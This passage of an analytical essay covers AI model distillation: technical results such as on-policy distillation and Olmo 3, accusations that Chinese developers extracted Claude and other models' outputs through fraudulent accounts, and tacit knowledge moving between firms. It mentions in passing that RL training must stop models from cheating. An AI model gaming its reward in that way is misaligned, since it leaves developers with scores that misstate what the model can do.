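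The Olmo 3 team built on this work. It fine-tuned its reasoning models on about 2.3 million examples, with traces largely from QwQ-32B and R1. *Olmo 3* gives the smaller model's scores after each later stage of training, which help to separate what came from imitation and what came afterwards:

| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
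| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics and programming, the model had most of its final ability before RL began. But further imitation could add little more. The model performed worse after the team fine-tuned it further on traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model.

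A teacher's outputs can still help a student that no longer benefits from copying them. The team paired each of the same traces with a worse answer from a model about one fiftieth the size, then trained Olmo 3 to prefer the trace. This preference training produced the gains in the middle column.

Leaders now usually hide their models' full traces from customers, so this method is harder to use on their models than on open ones. Followers can sometimes extract the traces anyway.

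### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Once it has to write by itself, one odd step can take it somewhere that none of the examples covered. On-policy distillation avoids this problem. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives the probability that it would have chosen each word at that point. For each word, the student receives a reward:

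reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

The student that confused "cat" with "car" gives "car" a probability of 11.9%, while the teacher gives it 0.2%, so the student gets a reward of −4 for writing "car". It gets +4 for writing "cat" and 0 for writing "dog", because the two models agree on the probability of "dog". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes this as a form of RL in which the teacher supplies a reward for every word. In ordinary RL on checkable problems, the model may get a single reward for thousands of words.

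The follower needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which requires the weights or a service that scores text. With ordinary access to a closed model, it can only ask the model to grade the finished answer, which gives far less information and costs more.

In 2026 a version of this method that combines several teachers spread among Chinese developers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi uses it. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples. It then copies the fine-tuned model several times and uses RL to make each copy a specialist in a field such as mathematics or software. Finally, the original fine-tuned model answers questions from all the fields, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each answer. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 also use the technique.

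Ma and colleagues tested on-policy distillation from several specialist models into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a scale where 0 is the student before distillation and 1 is the level of the specialists. The distilled student reached 0.94. Training one model by RL on all the fields at once reached 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' text reached 0.82. In software and instruction-following, the student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per field to approach the specialists, against 150,000 or more for joint RL. That comparison leaves out the RL that produced the specialists, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 samples in each field, so the saving applies once the specialists exist.

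In the experiment most relevant to copying a rival, they then replaced their own mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. With the specialist as teacher, the student had improved from 45.4% to 51.5% on AIME 2025 and from 54.5% to 65.3% on AIME 2026. With Qwen3-235B as teacher, it scored 45.6% and 51.6%, so it barely improved on AIME 2025 and got worse on AIME 2026. In a second version of the method, training collapsed and the student solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

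The specialist had started as a copy of the student, so the two wrote in similar ways and the specialist's scores were informative. The outsider gave low probabilities to much of the student's writing, whether it was right or wrong. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which the most capable of four teachers was the least effective. The paper argues that a teacher's effectiveness depends on whether it gives higher probabilities to the words in the student's correct answers than to the words in the incorrect ones.

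Some methods can work around the mismatch. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first can rescue training that would otherwise fail. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that copies the change RL made to a teacher rather than the teacher's overall behaviour. This requires the teacher's probabilities from before and after RL, which no closed developer is likely to offer.

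Combining specialists doesn't always work well, even inside one company. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that some abilities transferred much less well than others, even though every question went to the right teacher. Fields with long answers contribute more words, so they dominate the training. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), smaller translation models taught by a 12-billion-parameter model came close to versions trained with their own RL, but did not consistently match them.

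### What limits the student

The quality of the student's base model matters as well as its size. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen model with under half as many parameters. A follower with a poor base model can't reach the frontier through distillation.

The gains from fine-tuning on traces also don't extend to every kind of task. Fine-tuning raised the OpenThoughts student's average score from 24.0% to 55.3%, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Traces can teach a small model to work carefully through a problem, but they can't supply all the facts and concepts that a large model learned in pretraining.

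A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, small students often learn more from a smaller model's short traces than from a stronger model's long ones. Lambert writes that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. Followers may therefore get much of the benefit of distillation from models well below the frontier, including open ones. If so, distillation gives followers less access to the leader's latest advances than its critics suppose, but it is harder for the leader to prevent.

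A student can outperform its teacher in some respects. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student ended with a lower loss than its teacher. Their formula can't reproduce this because it only adds positive amounts to the teacher's loss. In Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, the student that combined specialist teachers beat them on five of seven tests. A student can also combine teachers with different strengths. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), the teacher assigned to a field was right on only 52.9% of the training samples, but at least one teacher was right on 65.7%.

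Further training after the copying can also take a student past its teacher. After a long RL run, the final 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, while R1, one of its teachers, had scored 79.8% in DeepSeek's own tests. But Olmo scored lower than R1 on the GPQA science questions, with 57.5% to R1's 71.5%. At the frontier, according to Interconnects, a version of Claude Sonnet overtook Claude Opus, the larger model that Lambert thinks had helped to train it.

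These cases show that a student model can outperform its teacher. But the gains came from RL, several teachers or a company's full access to its own models, not from simply collecting a better model's answers.

### Does RL make distillation less important?

In 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that distillation was now happening during RL and becoming more important. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, replied that distillation doesn't work this way. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, had argued something similar in June. Both have practical experience, since Olmo 3 and Zyphra's models were trained on other models' outputs.

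They argue that a stronger model's outputs mainly help a follower get started. The follower uses perhaps a million examples in SFT or mid-training so that its model makes sensible attempts at a new kind of problem. RL comes next, and it now accounts for much more of the final performance than it used to. Most of the compute in RL goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. The difficult work is building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating, and the follower has to do all of it itself.

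Millidge adds that a follower could do without the seed. It could sample many answers from its own model, train on the correct ones and repeat until the model is good enough for RL to work. It could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He thinks Chinese developers learn from American models because it is much cheaper, and that losing access wouldn't slow them much.

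The best evidence for this comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained model and used RL without any example traces. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. Because the pretraining text might already have contained traces from other models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model released before OpenAI's o1. It scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

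A small set of starting examples can determine whether reinforcement learning (RL) works at all. DeepSeek's early attempts to train models with 7 and 16 billion parameters by RL alone produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME math exam, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. R1-Zero, also trained by RL alone, mixed languages and was hard to read. R1, which had a few thousand starting examples and further rounds of fine-tuning and RL, scored 65.9% in programming, against 50.0% for R1-Zero. Because of those further rounds, the difference can't be credited to the examples alone.

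A follower may also need to seed its models with a leader's outputs repeatedly. Lambert accepts that distillation is probably very useful when a model enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics test on which American models are far ahead. Leaders have their advantage in new fields, and if they keep opening them, training on their outputs could save followers time in each one, even while RL supplies most of the final score.

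If experts could replace a leader's outputs at ten times the price, distillation would not be essential, but it would still lower the imitation cost ratio. Followers can also use a strong model for less visible jobs, such as cleaning data or writing tests. The Olmo team, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write test cases that filtered out faulty programs.

Xiaomi's experiment fits both sides of the argument. Xiaomi used its own RL to produce the specialist models that taught the final model, as Lambert and Millidge would expect. But it had earlier fine-tuned the model partly on examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

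Lambert and Millidge are probably right about where outputs enter the training process, and right that RL leaves followers with a lot of work they can't copy. They are less convincing when they argue that the outputs add little as a starting point for RL. None of these studies gives a large model the same RL with and without a frontier model's outputs and measures the difference. The closest experiments favour distillation, but they used small models and much less RL than leading developers now use.

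### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI bases its estimate of a several-fold saving on three comparisons and calls the evidence beyond a few benchmarks "shoddy".

Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the science test scores of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by distillation, and orders of magnitude more to match their mathematics test scores. This large difference suggests that the compute saved depends heavily on what the model was trained on during distillation.

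Another is Olmo 3, which came close to Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The two models are the same size, so this saved roughly five-sixths of the training compute. But Olmo 3 also benefited from many other improvements, and Epoch AI treats the saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The comparison also excludes the compute used to make the artificial data, which was millions of chip-hours according to Interconnects.

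Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than its full-size models, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the 2023 imitation experiments showed that such preferences can hide large differences in ability, and the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. OpenAI also has full access to its own teacher models, so a rival that sees only text may not be able to match its results.

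The three comparisons measure different savings, in pretraining compute, training tokens and parameters. None involves a follower that copied a closed frontier model and then did large-scale RL, the case that matters most for a lead. A several-fold saving is a reasonable guess, but the lag depends heavily on the exact number. In the earlier example of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a twofold saving would leave a lag of about eight months, and a sixfold saving would cut it to two and a half.

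## How much distillation explains the progress of Chinese developers

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale, and some officials think this is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to the frontier. There is good evidence that several Chinese developers did it. How much they gained is harder to establish, because outsiders can't see their training data and many of the people estimating the gain have a stake in the answer.

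### What the American companies reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to passages quoted in The News, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised their origin to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The same month, Google disclosed an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

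The most detailed account of distillation by Chinese developers is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

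MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and tool use. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered programming, data analysis, tool use and images, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and to suggest replies to political questions that would get past Chinese censorship.

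Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported for Reuters that the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns using technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's product plans. Nobody outside the company has verified its counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and uses the accusations to argue for tighter chip controls. But OpenAI and Google described similar behaviour, and Toner (2026), who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the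 Judiciary* that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

### The claim that distillation is the core

The US government made stronger claims than the companies did. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these Chinese companies' development strategy.

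The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because outputs are cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in roughly a year. A company would pay that, and go to the trouble of getting access, even for a modest improvement. A large campaign shows that the company found the outputs useful, but not that it depended on them.

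The White House had been more careful in an April memo, saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). This fits the difference between Chinese models' scores on public and private tests. Lebovic thinks the memo's claim no longer always holds, and cites the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. But if a distilled model does better than its teachers at something, the extra ability must have come from somewhere other than those teachers.

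### From exchanges to tokens

The amount of usable text the exchanges produced matters more than their number. Epoch AI guessed that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges (a round figure below Anthropic's count) of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

The figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption taken from Nathan Lambert, who suggested a range of 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects. The table applies both ends of that range to Anthropic's counts, along with a much lower figure of 1,000 to show how much the results depend on the assumption.

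| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 million | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

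The exact length of the exchanges hardly matters for MiniMax and Alibaba. MiniMax's total would fall to 4 billion tokens only if its exchanges averaged about 300 tokens. Lambert compares the totals with the 20 billion tokens that the Olmo 3 team used for SFT, and thinks ten times as much would be reasonable to train on. So MiniMax could have built a large part of its fine-tuning data from Claude's outputs.

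DeepSeek's total is below 4 billion tokens in every column. Lambert thinks that so few exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and that a small team probably made them. But the count covers only Claude, so it leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

Tokens from Claude and R1 may also differ in value. R1's examples contained its full reasoning traces, which Anthropic tries to keep from Claude's customers. In long programming tasks, each request usually repeats the earlier conversation, so a count of all tokens would include the same text many times. Some of the traffic wasn't training data. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax's own programmers used Claude to write software. The totals are best read as upper limits on the useful text from these campaigns.

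A small number of exchanges can still matter if a company uses them well. Anthropic says some of the prompts were meant to produce tens of thousands of RL tasks. Lambert and Beren Millidge argue that distillation can't replace the hard work of building RL tasks. If Claude wrote some of the tasks, it did part of that work, although the follower still had to check them and run the training.

### Do the dates fit?

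The agencies list the American models that each company used, and many of those listed for DeepSeek came out too late to have contributed to the models that made it famous. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies say that it trained them on data from, among others, Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (both August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September). The agencies also date the campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, so it ended before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

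The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and it could have used every model on the list for V3.2. The MiniMax entry has the same problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, one of its listed sources, came out in November, so data from that model can only have helped a later version.

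GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before the original V3 and R1, but neither wrote long reasoning traces, and R1's advance was in reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was also available. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden traces, but the agencies don't name o1 among DeepSeek's sources. DeepSeek's experiments showed that RL could produce strong reasoning without example traces, so the public evidence doesn't show that distillation caused R1's main advance. Distillation may well have supplied other parts of the training data.

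Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 came out much closer together. In July, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September and called the amount of data significant, but gave no figure. Researchers told the South China Morning Post that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

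Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a new frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3.

Xia left out Fable's first release. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (Valletta Software, *Claude Fable 5 Is Back*, 2026). Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so the public could use Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before then.

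Three days could have been enough to collect useful data. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a company would have gathered 1.9 million exchanges in that time, more than the roughly one million examples developers typically use for SFT. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows that a prepared company can move that fast. More than a month then remained before K3's launch. The later stages of training took about nine days for Olmo 3, a much smaller model.

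K3's pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished by June, so the dates rule out Fable as an important source for it. A late round of supervised fine-tuning on Fable's outputs is still possible, but the long RL stage comes after that, which leaves little time for Fable to have shaped most of what K3 can do. The dates fit some use of Fable with a limited effect better than they fit either Kratsios's accusation or Xia's joke.

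Fable was also only one of the models that the agencies list for Moonshot. The others include several older Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which were available many months before K3. If older models supplied most of the seed data, K3 could have benefited a good deal from distillation without using Fable at all. (The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so not every entry involved evading restrictions.)

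The timing of the overall convergence is stronger evidence against the claim that distillation explains it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, compares the best American and Chinese models on the ECI. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI date the distillation campaigns from late 2024 onwards. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore came before most of the documented distillation, and the gap grew during the first year in which distillation was heavily used.

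That comparison isn't decisive. SCSP estimated the scores by eye from a chart, and Chinese developers may have trained on American outputs before anyone was tracking them. ChatGPT's answers were also widespread on the web by 2023. The gap might have grown more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP, which wants stronger action against the practice, warns that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

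### One factor among several

Reuters searched more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of distillation in China. Its findings, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), suggest that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a paper from November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

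A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. Once an American model answers a difficult question, a Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

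The published examples are strong evidence that the practice is common. They are weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because they mostly concern small specialised ones and use far less data than the campaigns Anthropic described. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but its documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

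American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

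Toner holds a similar view. She told the Senate that the campaigns must have provided some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other ways of obtaining American secrets.

Millidge objects more broadly to treating distillation as peculiar to China. American developers train on solutions they buy from human experts, which he calls "distilling from humans instead". Chinese developers get similar material from American models and from one another. He sees no fundamental reason why China couldn't build its own industry to supply expert data.

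It might take a while, though. Visits to most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 turned up no equivalent of the American companies that sell expert data, according to Interconnected, an investment newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects. One team had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. The newsletter argues that distillation mainly makes up for this shortage, and that losing it would be a temporary setback. It predicts that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most, because developers inside large technology companies have other sources of data.

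The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lambert and Millidge ask what produces most of a Chinese model's ability, while American officials ask why the gap is so small. Distillation could contribute a small part of a model's ability and still narrow the gap substantially. Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grows twelvefold each year, as in the earlier example, and that training on outputs doubles a follower's effective compute. A follower that is now six months behind would be a little over nine months behind without the outputs. If the outputs instead quadruple its effective compute, it would be nearly 13 months behind without them.

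Those differences of three to seven months would be less than a fifth of the progress Chinese developers have made since 2023, but still large compared with the present lag. If Epoch AI is right in its guess that outputs are worth a several-fold increase in compute, distillation would be one of the main reasons Chinese developers are months and not a year behind. But that guess is based on little evidence, and the effect is likely smaller if Lambert is right that distillation isn't crucial. The public record supports a real contribution, probably concentrated in programming and tool use, but not the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

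### How to measure the effect

The most direct test would be how Chinese models progress after their developers lose access to American ones. If American officials are right, Chinese developers should fall much further behind and stay there. Millidge expects little change. Interconnected forecasts a temporary slowdown that affects the independent companies most.

Fable's 18-day withdrawal in June was too short to test this, and Freifeld reported no interruption to older Claude models. A longer cut-off would be hard to interpret. Developers could keep using outputs they had already collected or switch to open-weight teachers, so the effect might not appear for a generation or two of models. Tighter chip controls could slow them at the same time. A twofold effect on compute would add only about three months to the lag, roughly the difference between Kimi K3's lags on two popular indexes. Testers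 would need to run the same private tests on several companies' models before and after the cut-off.

Another approach is to compare developers that distil heavily with developers that don't. Interconnected suggested comparing independent companies with those inside large technology groups, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the latter distilling. But Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, which is one of those large groups, became public around the same time, and Alibaba's campaign was the largest of all. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi are not among the six companies in the advisory, but nobody has shown that they don't distil, and Xiaomi has trained on outputs from one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These three also differ from the independent companies in money, chips and data, any of which could explain a difference in results.

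How much a company distilled might be more informative than whether it did. If outputs from Claude were decisive, the companies that used them most should have gained the most. MiniMax, with 87 times as many recorded exchanges as DeepSeek, had the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in December. But Alibaba had more than twice as many exchanges as MiniMax, and its model ranked lower. The comparison covers only four companies and the counts come from only one American supplier, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

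Comparing skills within a single model works better, because the company's compute and staff are the same for all of them. Anthropic's records show which skills each campaign targeted and when. If MiniMax's next model improved much more on the targeted skills than on others, and the same happened with the skills MiniMax pursued after switching to the newer Claude, general progress would be hard to accept as the explanation. Chinese models are in fact closest to the frontier in popular programming tasks, which the campaigns targeted. But companies also put more of their own effort into the skills they most want, so investigators would have to compare skills that got similar amounts of reinforcement learning.

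The developers could settle this with an experiment. They could take one base model, fine-tune one copy on outputs from American models and another on data from their own models or human experts, and then give both the same RL. The difference in final scores would measure how much the American outputs helped that model. To find how much compute the outputs saved, they could train the second copy longer until it matched the first. A Chinese company with nothing to hide could publish this comparison, but it would have to admit that it trained the first copy on American outputs.

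## What leaves with staff and in conversation

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs still has to work out which settings to use and which ideas to drop. The leader's staff know much of this, and they can pass it on by changing jobs or talking to friends at other companies.

### What a researcher takes along

A departing researcher may remember a few specific methods, but knowing what failed can be as useful, because companies rarely publish their failures. If a problem has ten plausible solutions and only one works, a follower testing them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average. Hiring someone who has seen six of them fail cuts the average to 2.5, even if that person has no idea which of the other four works. Trial runs, failed runs and comparisons took more than four fifths of the computing time in the Olmo 3 project, so skipping known failures could save a lot of computing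 time.

The researcher also knows roughly which settings to start from and can judge whether a promising small result deserves a bigger test. Some of this is tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down.

To study how tacit knowledge spreads, the sociologist Harry Collins followed one invention, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, from laboratory to laboratory (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

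Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one. Of the 12 main transfers of information he traced, four involved a person moving for a long period. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

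Scientists did hold things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found that shape impossible to machine. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

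Other details that looked trivial were essential. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that the laser would not work if an electrical lead was too long, because the lead then had too much inductance. He reported in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody succeeded in building the laser with help from a "middle man" who had not built one himself. A lack of tacit knowledge can delay experts for much longer than it did here. Collins reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) that Western scientists took 20 years to repeat some Russian measurements of sapphire, partly because they lacked such knowledge.

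AI methods should be easier to pass on in writing than lasers, because a rival with the same code and data can run the same program. But AI developers, like laser builders, may not know which of their many choices matter. A follower with only a written description could spend months perfecting a step that works just as well when done roughly, which someone who has trained a similar model can warn it about. Gossip is less useful when it comes from people who know that a method worked but have never used it.

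### Whether job moves spread knowledge

Economists can trace ideas through patents, because each patent cites earlier ones. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of their holders. They found that knowledge tended to stay within certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers spread it locally when they changed employers.

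The law may help explain why people in Silicon Valley changed employers so often. Many companies ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join or start a rival for some time after leaving. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. California refused to enforce these agreements, while Massachusetts enforced them. The political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's success to a business culture that encouraged people to change jobs, and Gilson argued that the law had shaped that culture.

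Gilson thought California's ban on non-competes solved a problem that companies couldn't solve alone. Each company gains from hiring its rivals' engineers but wants to keep its own, so none has much reason to give up non-competes while others use them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) also noted that Silicon Valley's companies try to stop valued employees from leaving, as companies elsewhere do. The ban dates from the 1870s and had nothing to do with technology.

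Two regions differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question. *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) studied college-educated men across the United States. It found that those in California's computer industry, both inside and outside Silicon Valley, changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters in other states. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than anyone else. The law therefore seems to allow job-hopping without being enough to cause it.

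Changes in state law provide a better test. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, examined every change in how strictly American states enforced non-competes between 1991 and 2014. After an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement, a state's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16 to 18%. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. Companies invested more in research and other intangible assets, as supporters of non-competes would expect, but still produced fewer patents.

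*Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) found that patenting fell 13% after an average-sized increase in the enforceability of non-compete agreements. Several of its results suggest that this was partly because knowledge moved more slowly. Inventors changed jobs less often, and patenting fell most in the technologies where mobility fell most. The effect was also twice as large for patents that cited other American companies as for patents that did not.

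Some of the loss may come from people ending up in the wrong jobs. Mueller, in *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*, tracked 600,000 American inventors and found that stricter enforcement of these agreements made them 25% more likely to move to another industry, and that their new jobs suited them less well.

This is good evidence that mobility helps innovation, but weaker evidence about how it affects leads. If every company learns more from every other, the frontier may advance faster while followers stay just as far behind. Patents are also an imperfect guide to AI, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

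### Why engineers help their rivals

People can pass on what they know without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American companies that made steel from scrap in small mills. He chose the four largest, six others at random, and one that people in the industry had described as unusual. Staff at all of them except the unusual one routinely traded know-how with other companies, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free.

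An engineer with a problem would call someone at another company. That person would help if the information wasn't vital and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept track of favours, but people felt strongly obliged to return them.

Von Hippel worked out when such a trade benefits both sides. Let R be what a piece of know-how is worth to a company when its rival has it too, and ΔR the extra value of being the only one of the two to have it. If each company starts with one such piece that the other lacks, each one's know-how is worth R + ΔR. After a swap, both companies have both pieces, which are worth 2R to each. Both gain if R is greater than ΔR.

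The table uses invented figures, with R set at $1 million. It shows the value to one company of each possible outcome.

| Outcome | ΔR = $0.4 million | ΔR = $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company shares | $1.4 million | $2.5 million |
| Both share | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| It learns from its rival and gives nothing back | $2.4 million | $3.5 million |
| It shares and gets nothing back | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

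Even in the middle column, a company does best in any single exchange by taking information without sharing any. Trading lasts because the engineers expect to need each other again. In the right-hand column, two companies both do better if they keep their secrets than if they share them, so they have nothing to gain from trading.

Aerospace engineers interviewed by von Hippel's team behaved much as this predicts. They normally shared know-how freely, but stopped when their companies were about to compete for an important government contract and resumed once it was awarded. A rival could have worked out the same know-how itself, but not before the bidding deadline.

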